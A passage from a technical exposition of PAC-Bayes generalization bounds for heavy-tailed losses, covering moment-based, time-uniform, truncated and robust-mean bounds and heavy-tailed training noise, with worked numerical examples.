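$$M^{1/p}\left(\frac{p\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta\big)}{(p-1)\,n}\right)^{(p-1)/p}.$$

At $p=2$ this is exactly the ideal sub-Gaussian formula with $M$ in place of $s^2$. In the running example with $M=1$, the bound is 0.447 at $p=2$ and 0.67 at $p=1.5$, where the loss may have infinite variance. In both cases the bound depends logarithmically on confidence. Alquier and Guedj's bound, which also covers losses with finite variance, is about $10^{2170}$ in the same example.

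Since $\lambda$ must not depend on the data, the user needs a grid of candidate values here too. If each candidate is twice the previous one, the best candidate is within a factor $\sqrt2$ of the ideal $\lambda$. Using it instead of the ideal increases the bound by at most about 6% at $p=2$ and 3% at $p=1.5$. The grid also adds the logarithm of the number of candidates to the divergence.

The price of heavier tails is a slower rate in $n$. The table keeps $M=1$, a divergence of 5,000 nats and $\delta=0.05$.

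| $p$ | Bound at $n=50{,}000$ | Bound at $n=500{,}000$ | Limit on $A$, in nats per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 1.75 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 1.1 | 1.01 | 0.82 | 0.09 |

The last column comes from checking whether these bounds improve on what their assumptions already imply, as they should. By Jensen's inequality, the average population loss is at most $M^{1/p}$, so assuming $M\le1$ already implies a population loss of at most 1, without any data. The PAC-Bayes bound on the gap is below 1 only if $A$ is below $(p-1)/p$. Even then, the guarantee improves on the assumption only if the training loss is small enough, which means below 0.33 in the running example at $p=1.5$.

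The earlier example was a classifier that is wrong on 1% of examples, with a loss of 20 on each and almost no loss on the others. Its smallest valid sub-Gaussian parameter was 6.5, which gave a bound of 2.9. Its second moment is only 4, so the bound drops to 0.89, still more than four times the classifier's population loss of 0.2. Lowering $p$ to 1.1 reduces the bound to 0.31, even though this loss is bounded and so has finite moments of every order. With a tenth of a nat of divergence per example, the argument cannot rule out that training found weights whose rare errors the sample missed. A lower $p$ helps because it puts less weight on those errors.

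If a loss can be negative but has a lower limit, subtracting that limit makes it nonnegative. The proof works at each fixed $w$, so the limit may vary with $w$, as it does for the negative log-likelihood of a regression model that learns its own noise variance. Shifting also helps when the loss has a known positive minimum. In the running example, shifting a loss that is always 1 reduces the bound from 0.447 to zero.

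### Infinite variance and nonlinear functions

*Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Aminian, 2026) derives uniform, information-theoretic and PAC-Bayesian bounds for losses that can have infinite variance. It assumes a bounded moment of order $1+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The bounds have rate $n^{-\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)}$, which matches the formula above with $p=1+\epsilon$. The paper also applies the bounds to the Gibbs posterior and to noisy iterative algorithms.

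For weights fixed in advance, Aminian's inequality limits how far an average of nonnegative losses can fall below its mean:

$$\Pr\big(\text{gap}(w)\ge t\big)\le\exp\Big(-\Big(1-\frac1p\Big)\,n\,\Big(\frac{t^p}{m_p(w)}\Big)^{1/(p-1)}\Big).$$

Eshima and colleagues extend it from averages to general functions of independent inputs, with the same constants. The classical tool for such functions, McDiarmid's inequality, requires that changing one input never moves the function by more than a fixed amount, a condition that an unbounded loss usually violates. The new inequality restricts only how much the function could rise.

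Let $f$ be a function of the dataset, and let $D_k$ be the amount by which $f$ could still rise if only example $k$ changed, in the most favourable way. Let $V$ be the largest possible value of

$$\sum_{k=1}^n\mathbb E\big[D_k^p\,\big|\,\text{all examples except }k\big].$$

If $V$ is finite, then

$$\Pr\big(f-\mathbb Ef\ge t\big)\le\exp\Big(-\Big(1-\frac1p\Big)\Big(\frac{t^p}{V}\Big)^{1/(p-1)}\Big).$$

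When $f$ is the gap at fixed weights, the most favourable change sets the loss on example $k$ to its minimum. So $D_k$ is at most $\ell(w,z_k)/n$ and $V$ is at most $m_p(w)\,n^{1-p}$, which gives Aminian's inequality.

The proof uses the fact that the logarithm of $\mathbb E\,e^{\beta(f-\mathbb Ef)}$ equals a KL divergence, from the true distribution of the dataset to a version reweighted by $e^{\beta f}$. Eshima and colleagues show that this divergence is at most the largest possible sum of the corresponding divergences for single examples. They call this step reverse KL tensorization, because the classical argument uses the two distributions in the opposite order. The scalar inequality then bounds each single-example term. The classical direction gives the same dependence on $t$ with a worse constant.

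One consequence is a guarantee for every model in a class at once. Take $f$ to be the largest gap over a class of models with nonnegative losses. At first sight $D_k$ depends on the largest loss that any model in the class has on example $k$, which could be enormous. But consider the model with the largest gap when example $k$ is left out of the training loss. Putting the example back lowers that model's gap by its loss on the example divided by $n$, so $D_k$ is at most this amount. The choice of the model did not involve example $k$, so the conditional moment is at most the largest $p$-th moment of any single model in the class. With $M_p$ for that largest moment, every model satisfies

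$$L\;\le\;\hat L+2\,\mathfrak R_n+M_p^{1/p}\left(\frac{p\ln\frac1\delta}{(p-1)n}\right)^{(p-1)/p}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_n$ measures how well the losses of the class can correlate with random signs. A finite $M_p$ does not make $\mathfrak R_n$ finite, and for a network with unrestricted weights $M_p$ itself is usually infinite. PAC-Bayes avoids both problems by averaging over the posterior.

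The stability bounds for SGD all assume bounded losses. Eshima and colleagues call stability with heavy-tailed losses a promising application of their inequality, but they do not prove a stability bound for such losses.

### Bounds that hold at every sample size

All the bounds so far assume a sample size fixed in advance. If a developer instead keeps collecting data, recomputes the bound after each batch and stops when it is small enough, the sample size depends on the data and a fixed-size bound is no longer valid. For fixed weights, a 95% bound that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ is certain to fail at some sample size if the data keep coming and the loss has a positive, finite variance.

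The one-sided proof needs only a small change to cover this. Think of a gambler who starts with one pound and multiplies it, for each new example, by

$$\exp\Big(\lambda\big(L(w)-\ell(w,z_i)\big)-\frac{\lambda^p}{p}m_p(w)\Big).$$

The average multiplier is at most 1, so the game is fair or unfavourable. The gambler's fortune is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale, a process whose expected next value is never above its current value. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the gambler holds more than $1/\delta$ pounds at one particular time is at most $\delta$. Ville's inequality, from 1939, gives the same bound on the chance of ever reaching $1/\delta$ pounds. If the gambler stops on reaching that amount, the game is still not favourable, so the expected final fortune is at most one pound and Markov's inequality gives the bound.

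Averaging the gambler's fortune over weights drawn from the prior gives another supermartingale. Ville's inequality and the change of measure then show that the bound with a fixed $\lambda$ holds for all $n$ and all posteriors at once, with no extra term. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, prove a general theorem of this kind and recover many earlier bounds from it, including second-moment ones. They left open whether a time-uniform bound holds when only the $p$-th moment is bounded. For nonnegative losses and $1<p\le2$, the gambler's fortune gives such an upper bound on the population loss.

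The guarantee applies as training examples are added, not as SGD steps are taken. The posterior may change whenever new data arrive, but the prior must stay fixed. The data need not be independent. If they depend on the past, the theorem bounds the average of the conditional expected losses, provided the moment condition holds given the past. Chugg and colleagues warn that this replaces an assumption about the data with one about the losses.

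A fixed $\lambda$ is still tuned to one sample size. With $p=2$ and $M=1$, $\lambda=0.447$ is best for the running example. If the developer keeps this value while the dataset grows to 500,000 examples and the divergence stays the same, the bound falls to 0.25, whereas retuning $\lambda$ would lower it to 0.14.

A union bound is a cruder way to get the same kind of guarantee. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that it makes any PAC-Bayes bound valid at all sample sizes simultaneously. For example, the bound at sample size $n$ can have a failure probability of $\delta/(n(n+1))$. These probabilities add up to $\delta$, and each sample size can have its own $\lambda$. At $n=50{,}000$ this adds 21.6 nats to a divergence of 5,000, and the running example's bound rises from 0.447 to 0.448. The supermartingale is more elegant, but it hardly improves the bound when the divergence is this large.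 The increase is small because the bound depends on $\delta$ only through $\log(1/\delta)$. A bound that grows like $1/\sqrt\delta$ would become 50,000 times larger. The union bound also covers single-draw guarantees, even if the developer draws new weights at every sample size.

### The other direction

The one-sided bound does not limit how far the training loss can rise above the population loss. For heavy-tailed losses, a bound that does can have a width that grows only logarithmically in 1/δ, where δ is the allowed failure probability, but the width must also depend on the training data.

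Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2019), in *Efron-Stein PAC-Bayesian Inequalities*, prove one. Let $z'$ be an independent copy of the example $z$, and let $D=\ell(w,z)-\ell(w,z')$. This difference has a symmetric distribution, so

$$\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda D-\lambda^2D^2/2}=\mathbb E\big[\cosh(\lambda D)\,e^{-\lambda^2D^2/2}\big]\le1,$$

because $\cosh x\le e^{x^2/2}$. A huge loss makes $\lambda D$ huge, but the square in the exponent grows faster, so the expectation stays finite whatever the tails. Averaging the exponent over $z'$ keeps the expectation below 1, by Jensen's inequality. What remains is a statement about the observed loss, its mean and a variance term that includes the observed loss squared.

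The inequality holds for both signs of $\lambda$. Instead of choosing $\lambda$ from a grid, the proof averages over all values with Gaussian weights, a technique that statisticians call the method of mixtures. In the slightly sharper version that *A note on a confidence bound of Kuzborskij and Szepesvári* (2021) gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Big|\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}[\text{gap}(w)]\Big|\le\sqrt{2(V+y)\Big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta+\frac12\ln\Big(1+\frac Vy\Big)\Big)},$$

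where for nonnegative losses one may take

$$V=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(w,z_i)^2+m_2(w)\Big],$$

and $y>0$ is any number chosen in advance. The note credits the underlying machinery to Victor de la Peña and colleagues, and Kuzborskij and Szepesvári with showing that it applies here.

If both second moments in $V$ equal 1, the running example's bound is about 0.63 with $y=0.01/n$, which is $\sqrt2$ times the one-sided bound. If one of the 50,000 training losses is 125,000, it adds 2.5 to the average training loss and 6.25 to $V$. Even with zero divergence, the bound at $\delta=0.05$ is then at least 6.1, so the guarantee still holds but is too wide to be useful on that dataset.

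In *PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds for Heavy-Tailed Losses Through Supermartingales*, Haddouche and Guedj (2023) extend this approach with Ville's inequality, assuming only that the loss has bounded variance.

A trained model's certificate remains valid without the missing direction, although an extreme example in the training set raises both the training loss and the certificate. The missing direction matters for proving in advance that the certificate will be small. That requires showing that good weights also have a low training loss, and one outlier can prevent this. Capping large losses removes the problem. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2024) uses truncation in this way to derive high-probability bounds.

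### The moment that the sample cannot reveal

All of these bounds contain a moment of the loss over fresh data, which the user has to supply because it cannot be determined from the training set. Suppose the loss is zero except on one example in a million, where it is a million, so the population loss is 1. With probability 95%, a sample of 50,000 examples contains none of the bad ones, and the training loss and every moment estimated from the sample are zero. An analyst who concludes that the second moment is at most $M = 1$ gets a bound of 0.447, which is below the population loss. The true second moment is a million, which gives a correct but useless bound of 447.

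The self-normalised bound has the same gap, because only half of $V$ comes from observed losses. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári obtain a fully empirical version by also assuming that the loss is bounded. Neither a moment assumption nor a sub-Gaussian parameter can be verified, but the moment assumption is still progress because it is weaker.

Some losses need no separate bound on the moment $M$. For the 0–1 loss, $\ell^2=\ell$, so $M$ is the population error and we can solve the inequality for it. With 5% training error, the running example gives a population error of at most 29%, close to the 27% from the square-root bound for losses in $[0,1]$.

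For unbounded losses, knowing the shape of the distribution can replace knowing its size. Suppose that $m_2(w)\le\kappa L(w)^2$ at every $w$, as in Gaussian linear regression, where $\kappa=3$ however large the errors are. The one-sided proof still works if $\lambda$ varies with the weights, because $L(w)$ does not depend on the dataset. Setting $\lambda=c/L(w)$ and choosing the best constant $c$ gives

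$$\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}\left[\frac{\hat L(w)}{L(w)}\right]\ge1-\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta\big)}{n}}.$$

As before, the constant $c$ has to be chosen from a grid. With $\kappa=3$, the training loss is on average at least 22% of the population loss in the running example, and at least 75% with ten times the data and the same divergence. The user no longer has to know the scale of the loss, but still has to justify the value of $\kappa$, which is a million for the one-in-a-million loss.

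## What is gained by truncating the loss or using a robust average?

For a nonnegative loss, the ordinary training loss gives an upper bound on the population loss that depends only logarithmically on the inverse of the failure probability. It gives no such lower bound, and no such upper bound for losses with no lower limit, such as the negative of a payoff. Truncation and robust averages address both problems by limiting the influence of any single example.

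### How one example can ruin an average

With the weights fixed, the loss could be zero except on one example in 50 billion, where it is about 224,000. The population loss would then be almost zero, and the variance of the loss would be 1. A training set of 50,000 examples contains one of the bad examples with probability one in a million, and the training loss is then about 4.5, which matches Chebyshev's bound on the deviation at $\delta=10^{-6}$. For a Gaussian loss with the same variance, the bound would be 0.024.

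In *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, Catoni (2010) used a symmetric version of this example to show that Chebyshev's inequality is almost exact. For every $\delta$ below $1/e$, there is a distribution with variance $v$ for which the average differs from the true mean by about $\sqrt{v/(n\delta)}$ with probability $\delta$. So no theorem that assumes only finite variance can bound the ordinary average's error on both sides by a quantity that grows only as fast as $\ln(1/\delta)$.

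The bad distribution changes with $n$ and $\delta$, so the result is often less serious than it sounds. If the kurtosis (the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance) also has a known upper bound, Catoni finds that the ordinary average behaves much as it would for Gaussian data until the failure probability falls to about $1/n$. A developer with 50,000 examples who wants 95% confidence about one fixed model accepts a failure probability of 0.05, far above $1/n = 0.00002$.

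PAC-Bayes bounds can require extremely small failure probabilities. A divergence of 5,000 nats corresponds to picking one of $e^{5{,}000}$ equally likely models, and a union bound with total failure probability $\delta=0.05$ allows each model a failure probability of about $10^{-2173}$. At this level, a bound's usefulness depends on whether it grows with a power of the inverse failure probability or only with its logarithm.

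### Robust averages

The simplest remedy is the median of means, which splits the losses into about $8\ln(1/\delta)$ groups, averages each group, and takes the median of those averages. At $\delta=10^{-6}$ this gives 111 groups of about 450 examples. One enormous loss distorts only one group average, so it hardly moves the median. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, prove an error bound of $\sqrt{32v\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, which is 0.094 here.

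Catoni's estimator is more accurate. It is the number $\theta$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\psi\big(\alpha(\ell_i-\theta)\big)=0,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\psi(x)$ is close to $x$ for small $x$ but grows at most logarithmically for large $x$. With $\psi(x)=x$ the solution would be the ordinary average. For the best $\alpha$, which depends on the variance and on $\delta$, the error is at most 0.024, the same as in the Gaussian case.

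This estimator also remains useful after a union bound over $e^{5{,}000}$ models. If each model's loss has variance at most 1, then with probability 95% every estimate is within 0.50 of its model's population loss. The median of means does not give this guarantee with these constants, since it would need to split 50,000 examples into about 40,000 groups.

Both methods need $\delta$ in advance. Lugosi and Mendelson report that no single estimator achieves a sub-Gaussian error at every $\delta$ if finite variance is the only assumption. They also report that when the loss has a finite $p$-th moment with $1<p\le2$, every estimator has an error of order $(\ln(1/\delta)/n)^{(p-1)/p}$ for some distribution. The one-sided bound on the ordinary training loss already has this rate, so a different average can improve only the constants.

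### Truncation step by step

Pierre Alquier worked out a PAC-Bayes version of truncation in his 2006 thesis. Choose a threshold $t$ and split a nonnegative loss into a capped part and an excess:

$$\ell=\min(\ell,t)+\max(\ell-t,0).$$

The capped part lies between 0 and $t$, so any bound for bounded losses applies after rescaling. A convenient one comes from *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, where Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues relax a bound equivalent to Maurer's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior and every $\gamma>1$ satisfy

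$$\mathbb E_Q[L_t]\le\kappa_\gamma\,\mathbb E_Q[\hat L_t]+\gamma\,t\,A,\qquad \kappa_\gamma=\gamma\ln\frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1},\qquad A=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n},$$

where $L_t$ and $\hat L_t$ are the population and training losses after capping. The factor $\kappa_\gamma$ always exceeds 1. It is 1.39 at $\gamma=2$ and 1.05 at $\gamma=10$, and it grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

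The excess never appears in the training data that the bound uses, so a moment has to control it. For every $\ell\ge0$ and $p>1$,

$$\max(\ell-t,0)\le\frac{(p-1)^{p-1}}{p^p}\cdot\frac{\ell^p}{t^{p-1}}.$$

At $p=2$ this says that the excess is at most $\ell^2/(4t)$. A higher threshold shrinks the excess but widens the range of the capped loss. With $M_p$ for the $p$-th moment averaged over the posterior, the two terms balance at $t=\frac{p-1}{p}\big(M_p/(\gamma A)\big)^{1/p}$, and the sum collapses to

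$$\mathbb E_Q[L]\le\kappa_\gamma\,\mathbb E_Q[\hat L_t]+M_p^{1/p}\,(\gamma A)^{(p-1)/p}.$$

The best threshold depends on the divergence, so the user again needs a grid of candidates, which adds the same small penalty to the bound as the grid for $\lambda$. In the note on finite moments, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derive bounds of this form and point out that, for a fixed divergence, the last term shrinks like $n^{-(p-1)/p}$, which is $1/\sqrt n$ at $p=2$ and approaches $1/n$ as $p$ grows. The bounds still depend on the confidence level only through $\ln(1/\delta)$.

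Their version discards losses above the threshold $t$ instead of capping them, and their constant for the discarded part is too small when $p>2$. If the loss is always just above $t$, the discarded part is the whole loss, but their formula includes only a fraction $1/(p-1)$ of it. Replacing that fraction with 1 corrects the bound without changing the rate.

The table gives the last term of the capped version in the running example, with $\gamma$ close to 1 and $M_p=1$.

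| $p$ | $n=50{,}000$ | $n=500{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.046 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.016 |
| $p\to\infty$ | 0.10 | 0.010 |

The bound depends strongly on the threshold. Alquier's choice, $t=\sqrt n$, gives a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ for every $p>2$. The choice $t=(M_pn)^{1/p}$ achieves the faster rate but does not depend on the divergence, and at $p=2$ it gives a bound of about 22 in the running example. The balanced threshold at $p=2$ is 1.6, not much above the root-mean-square loss of 1, but it would be 37 if the weights were fixed in advance.

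### When the fast rate applies

The numbers in the table bound the population loss only if the capped training loss is zero, because $\kappa_\gamma$ multiplies that loss and grows without bound as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A positive training loss requires a larger $\gamma$. In the running example with $p=2$, $M_2=1$ and no individual training loss above the threshold, a training loss of 0.05 gives a truncated bound of about 0.45 on the population loss, slightly better than the 0.50 from the one-sided bound on the ordinary training loss. At a training loss of 0.3, the truncated bound is worse, at 0.86 compared with 0.75.

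So these are not fast rates for the generalisation gap. A model that guesses coin flips has a loss in $[0,1]$, with all moments finite, and its training error still fluctuates by about $1/\sqrt n$. If the training loss stays positive as the dataset grows, this method's bound on the gap shrinks like $n^{-(p-1)/(2p-1)}$ with the best choice of $\gamma$ and $t$. At $p=2$ that is $n^{-1/3}$, slower than the $1/\sqrt n$ available without truncation. The rate is slower because the method uses only the range of the capped loss and ignores its second moment, which is also known.

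### Finite variance

A limit on the variance sounds weaker than a limit on the second moment, since a loss can be large on average and vary little. Let $v$ be the variance of the loss over both the draw of the weights from the posterior and the draw of a fresh example. The second moment is then $v$ plus the square of the average population loss. Substituting this into the bound for $p=2$ puts the population loss on both sides:

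$$\mathbb E_Q[L]\le\kappa_\gamma\,\mathbb E_Q[\hat L]+\sqrt{\gamma A\big(v+(\mathbb E_Q[L])^2\big)}.$$

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues split the square root in two and solve for the population loss. In many cases the resulting bound is smaller than Alquier and Guedj's finite-variance bound, which contains a power of $1/\delta$. With 10,000 examples, $v=1$, a $\chi^2$ divergence of 200, a training loss of 0.025 and $\delta=0.025$, the older bound is 0.92 and the new one is about 0.17. The older bound is smaller when the posterior is very close to the prior and $\delta$ is moderate. In the running example with zero training loss, the new bound is about 2.0. Much of that value comes from loose steps in the algebra, because solving the inequality above directly gives 0.33.

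The published theorem replaces $v$ by the largest variance at any fixed $w$, which is wrong because it ignores how much the population loss varies across the posterior. Suppose half of the prior's probability lies on weights with zero loss, and the other half is spread over a vast number of weights whose losses are independent, with mean 1,000 and variance 1. Such a loss can still be zero on one example in a million, so among enough weights there will be one with zero loss on the whole training set. Consider a posterior that puts 0.07% of its probability on this weight and the rest on the first half of the prior. Its training loss is zero and its divergence from the prior is 0.01 nats per example. At $n=50{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the published formula gives a bound of 0.27, but the population loss is 0.72. With the full variance $v$, which is about 720 here, the bound is valid but too loose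 to be useful.

Even the corrected bound depends less on the variance than its name suggests. If the loss stays near 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the squared population loss is the dominant term under the square root. The error of Catoni's estimator does not depend on where the loss is centred.

### Holland's soft truncation

Holland (2019), in *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails*, replaces the training loss by a smoothly truncated average,

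$$\hat L_\psi(w)=\frac sn\sum_{i=1}^n\psi\Big(\frac{\ell(w,z_i)}{s}\Big),\qquad \psi(u)=u-\frac{u^3}{6}\ \text{ for }|u|\le\sqrt2,$$

with $\psi$ constant at $\pm2\sqrt2/3$ beyond that. Unlike Catoni's estimator it needs no equation solving. For fixed weights with second moment $m_2$, setting $s=\sqrt{nm_2/(2\ln(1/\delta))}$ keeps the error below $\sqrt{2m_2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ with probability at least $1-2\delta$. In the running example with $m_2=1$ the scale $s$ is 91, and one training loss of 125,000 adds at most 0.0017 to this average, compared with 2.5 to the ordinary one.

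The PAC-Bayes theorem assumes that the second and third moments are bounded over all weights, along with a mild limit on the population loss. With $M_2$ for the limit on the second moment, it bounds the difference between $\mathbb E_Q[L]$ and $\mathbb E_Q[\hat L_\psi]$ by

$$\frac1{\sqrt n}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\frac12\ln\frac{8\pi M_2}{\delta^2}+M_2+\nu-1\Big)+O\Big(\frac1n\Big),\qquad \nu=\frac{\mathbb E_P\,e^{\sqrt n(L-\hat L_\psi)}}{\mathbb E_P\,e^{L-\hat L_\psi}}.$$

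The posterior that minimises this bound is a Gibbs distribution, with density proportional to $P(w)\,e^{-\sqrt n\hat L_\psi(w)}$.

The divergence appears without a square root, so it contributes 22 in the running example. The term $\nu$ can contribute more, and nobody can compute it because it contains the population loss. If one millionth of the prior's probability lies on weights whose population loss exceeds the robust average by 0.1, $\nu$ is about 5,000 and adds another 23. Holland warns that $\nu$ may grow with $n$, in which case the bound could converge more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$ or not at all. He sees this as a limitation of PAC-Bayes analysis under heavy tails.

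That seems too pessimistic. The trouble comes from tuning $s$ to $\delta$ alone and ignoring the divergence. The function $\psi$ satisfies $e^{-\psi(u)}\le1-u+u^2/2$, so for any fixed $s$,

$$\mathbb E_z\,e^{-\psi(\ell/s)}\le\exp\Big(-\frac{L(w)}s+\frac{m_2(w)}{2s^2}\Big).$$

From here the standard proof goes through with no extra term. The matching inequality $e^{\psi(u)}\le1+u+u^2/2$ handles the other direction. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

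$$\Big|\mathbb E_Q[L-\hat L_\psi]\Big|\le\frac{s\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac2\delta\big)}{n}+\frac{\mathbb E_Q[m_2(w)]}{2s}.$$

For the best $s$, which the user can again find on a grid, this bound is the ideal sub-Gaussian formula with the second moment in place of $s^2$. In the running example it equals 0.447 in both directions, and it requires no third moment and no lower limit on the loss.

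This does not improve an upper bound on a nonnegative loss, since the ordinary training loss also gives 0.447. The second direction helps with predictions made before training. If the same upper limit on the second moment holds for all weights, the population loss of the Gibbs posterior with density proportional to $P(w)\,e^{-n\hat L_\psi(w)/s}$ exceeds that of any other posterior by at most twice the other posterior's bound. No comparable guarantee holds for the ordinary training loss, because one outlier in a good model's losses can cause a different model to be chosen.

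The best $s$ in the running example is about 2.2, so the exponent in the corresponding Gibbs posterior multiplies the loss by about 22,400. Holland's Gibbs posterior multiplies it by only 224, so it follows the data much less closely. SGD samples from neither, but the bound holds for every posterior, so a developer can train on the ordinary loss and truncate it only when computing the certificate, regardless of the gradient noise.

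### Knowing more about the tail

Between sub-Gaussian losses and losses with a few finite moments lie those whose moment generating function exists near zero. Suppose the analyst knows a function $\Lambda$ with

$$\ln\mathbb E_z\,e^{\lambda(L(w)-\ell(w,z))}\le\Lambda(\lambda)$$

for every $w$ and for $\lambda$ up to some limit. The left side is the cumulant generating function of the loss with its sign reversed. The standard proof then bounds the average gap by $(A'+\Lambda(\lambda))/\lambda$ for any fixed $\lambda$. By grouping outcomes according to their divergence, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues obtain the smallest value over all $\lambda$, with $A'=(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(en/\delta))/n$ for divergences up to $n$.

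Sub-exponential losses typically have $\Lambda(\lambda)=\sigma^2\lambda^2/(2(1-c\lambda))$, where $\sigma^2$ plays the role of a variance and $c$ measures the heavier tail. The minimum is then

$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2A'}+cA',$$

a mixture of a $1/\sqrt n$ term and a $1/n$ term. According to Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, Catoni's 2004 bounds for sub-exponential losses covered only squared error with bounded regression functions, and they required a choice of $\lambda$ before seeing the data.

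For squared Gaussian errors, the extra term matters only when the training loss is too high. Suppose the loss is $Z^2$ at every $w$, with $Z$ standard Gaussian. When the training loss is too low, $\sigma^2=2$ and $c=0$ are valid, and the running example's bound is 0.63. When it is too high, $c=2$ and the bound is 0.83. Using the exact function, $\Lambda(\lambda)=\lambda-\frac12\ln(1+2\lambda)$, lowers the bound of 0.63 to 0.51, so knowing the shape of the distribution can improve the bound more than using a clever estimator.

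Haddouche and colleagues proposed another intermediate condition in 2021, a hypothesis-dependent range. The loss is bounded at each $w$, but the limit $K(w)$ may vary. In linear regression with inputs and labels of size at most 1, the squared error is at most $K(w)=(1+\|w\|)^2$. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note that the resulting bounds shrink more slowly than McAllester's when the loss is bounded. The condition itself does not force this. Hoeffding's lemma applies at each $w$, and keeping $K(w)^2$ inside the exponent until the change of measure gives, for the best $\lambda$,

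$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb E_Q[K(w)^2]\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta\big)}{2n}},$$

which is McAllester's rate. A posterior concentrated on weights of length 2 has $K=9$, though, and the running example's bound is then about 2.0.

The rates in the table hold for a fixed divergence. The bounds that use the ordinary or capped training loss are upper bounds on the population loss unless marked two-sided.

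| Assumption on the loss | Estimator | Rate in $n$ | Price in $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite variance, fixed weights | ordinary average, two-sided | $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/\sqrt\delta$ |
| Finite variance, fixed weights | median of means or Catoni's estimator, two-sided | $1/\sqrt n$ | $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$ |
| Nonnegative, finite $p$-th moment, $1<p\le2$ | ordinary training loss | $n^{-(p-1)/p}$ | $(\ln(1/\delta))^{(p-1)/p}$ |
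| Nonnegative, finite $p$-th moment, $p>1$ | capped training loss, times $\kappa_\gamma>1$ | $n^{-(p-1)/p}$ | $(\ln(1/\delta))^{(p-1)/p}$ |
| Nonnegative, finite variance over weights and examples | ordinary training loss, times a factor above 1 | $1/\sqrt n$ | $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$ |
| Nonnegative, second and third moments bounded | Holland's average, published theorem | $1/\sqrt n$, unless $\nu$ grows | $\ln(1/\delta)$ |
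| Finite second moment | Holland's average with $s$ tuned to the divergence, two-sided | $1/\sqrt n$ | $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$ |
| Sub-exponential | ordinary training loss | $1/\sqrt n+1/n$ | $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}+\ln(1/\delta)$, in the same order |
| Range $K(w)$ at each $w$ | ordinary training loss | $1/\sqrt n$ | $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$ |

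## Can the noise during training itself be heavy-tailed?

The SGLD calculations require Gaussian added noise. With α-stable noise, the divergence from any Gaussian prior is infinite. Dupuis and Şimşekli prove a high-probability bound for such training by using a heavy-tailed prior and a different estimate of the divergence.

Some researchers use α-stable noise to model SGD with large steps or small batches, although there is limited evidence that real gradient noise has infinite variance. Others inject α-stable noise into training, for example to escape sharp minima.

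### Training with jumps

The continuous-time model is

$$dw_t=-\nabla\hat F(w_t)\,dt-\lambda w_t\,dt+\sigma\,dX_t.$$

Here $\hat F$ is the average objective that training minimises, such as cross-entropy, which may differ from the loss in the bound. The weight decay has strength $\lambda$, and $X_t$ is an α-stable Lévy process with $1<\alpha<2$. A Lévy process has independent increments whose distribution depends only on the length of the time interval. Brownian motion is the continuous example, while an α-stable process moves by jumps, most tiny and a few very large.

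A computer runs the model in steps of size $\eta$:

$$w_{k+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_k-\eta\nabla\hat F(w_k)+\eta^{1/\alpha}\sigma\sqrt{A_k}\,G_k.$$

$G_k$ is a standard Gaussian vector, and $A_k$ is a positive random number with infinite mean when $\alpha<2$. All the weights share the same $A_k$, so a jump affects every weight at once. At $\alpha=1.8$, the noise in a given weight exceeds 100 times its scale about once in 22,000 steps. At $\alpha=2$, $A_k$ always equals 2 and the update is full-batch SGLD with weight decay and $\sigma^2=1/\beta$.

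### A heavy-tailed prior

The density $q_t$ of the weights obeys a fractional Fokker–Planck equation:

$$\partial_tq_t=-\sigma^\alpha(-\Delta)^{\alpha/2}q_t+\nabla\cdot\big(q_t\,(\nabla\hat F+\lambda w)\big),$$

$$-(-\Delta)^{\alpha/2}q(w)=C\int\frac{q(w+z)-q(w)}{\|z\|^{d+\alpha}}\,dz.$$

The ordinary Laplacian, which describes Gaussian noise, compares the density at a point with the density immediately around it. The fractional Laplacian compares it with the density everywhere, because the weights can jump between any two points. Jumps of length $\|z\|$ count in proportion to $\|z\|^{-(d+\alpha)}$, and the constant $C$ depends on $\alpha$ and $d$.

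Dupuis and Şimşekli take the prior $P$ to be the stationary distribution of the training process with the objective removed, leaving only weight decay and noise. This is an α-stable distribution with characteristic function $\exp(-\sigma^\alpha\|u\|^\alpha/(\alpha\lambda))$. Its density decays like $\|w\|^{-(d+\alpha)}$, slowly enough that a heavy-tailed posterior can have a finite divergence from it. At $\alpha=2$ it becomes the Gaussian prior from the entropy-flow argument for Langevin training.

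### The entropy flow

Let $v_t=q_t/p$ be the ratio of the posterior and prior densities. Its derivative formula resembles the Gaussian one:

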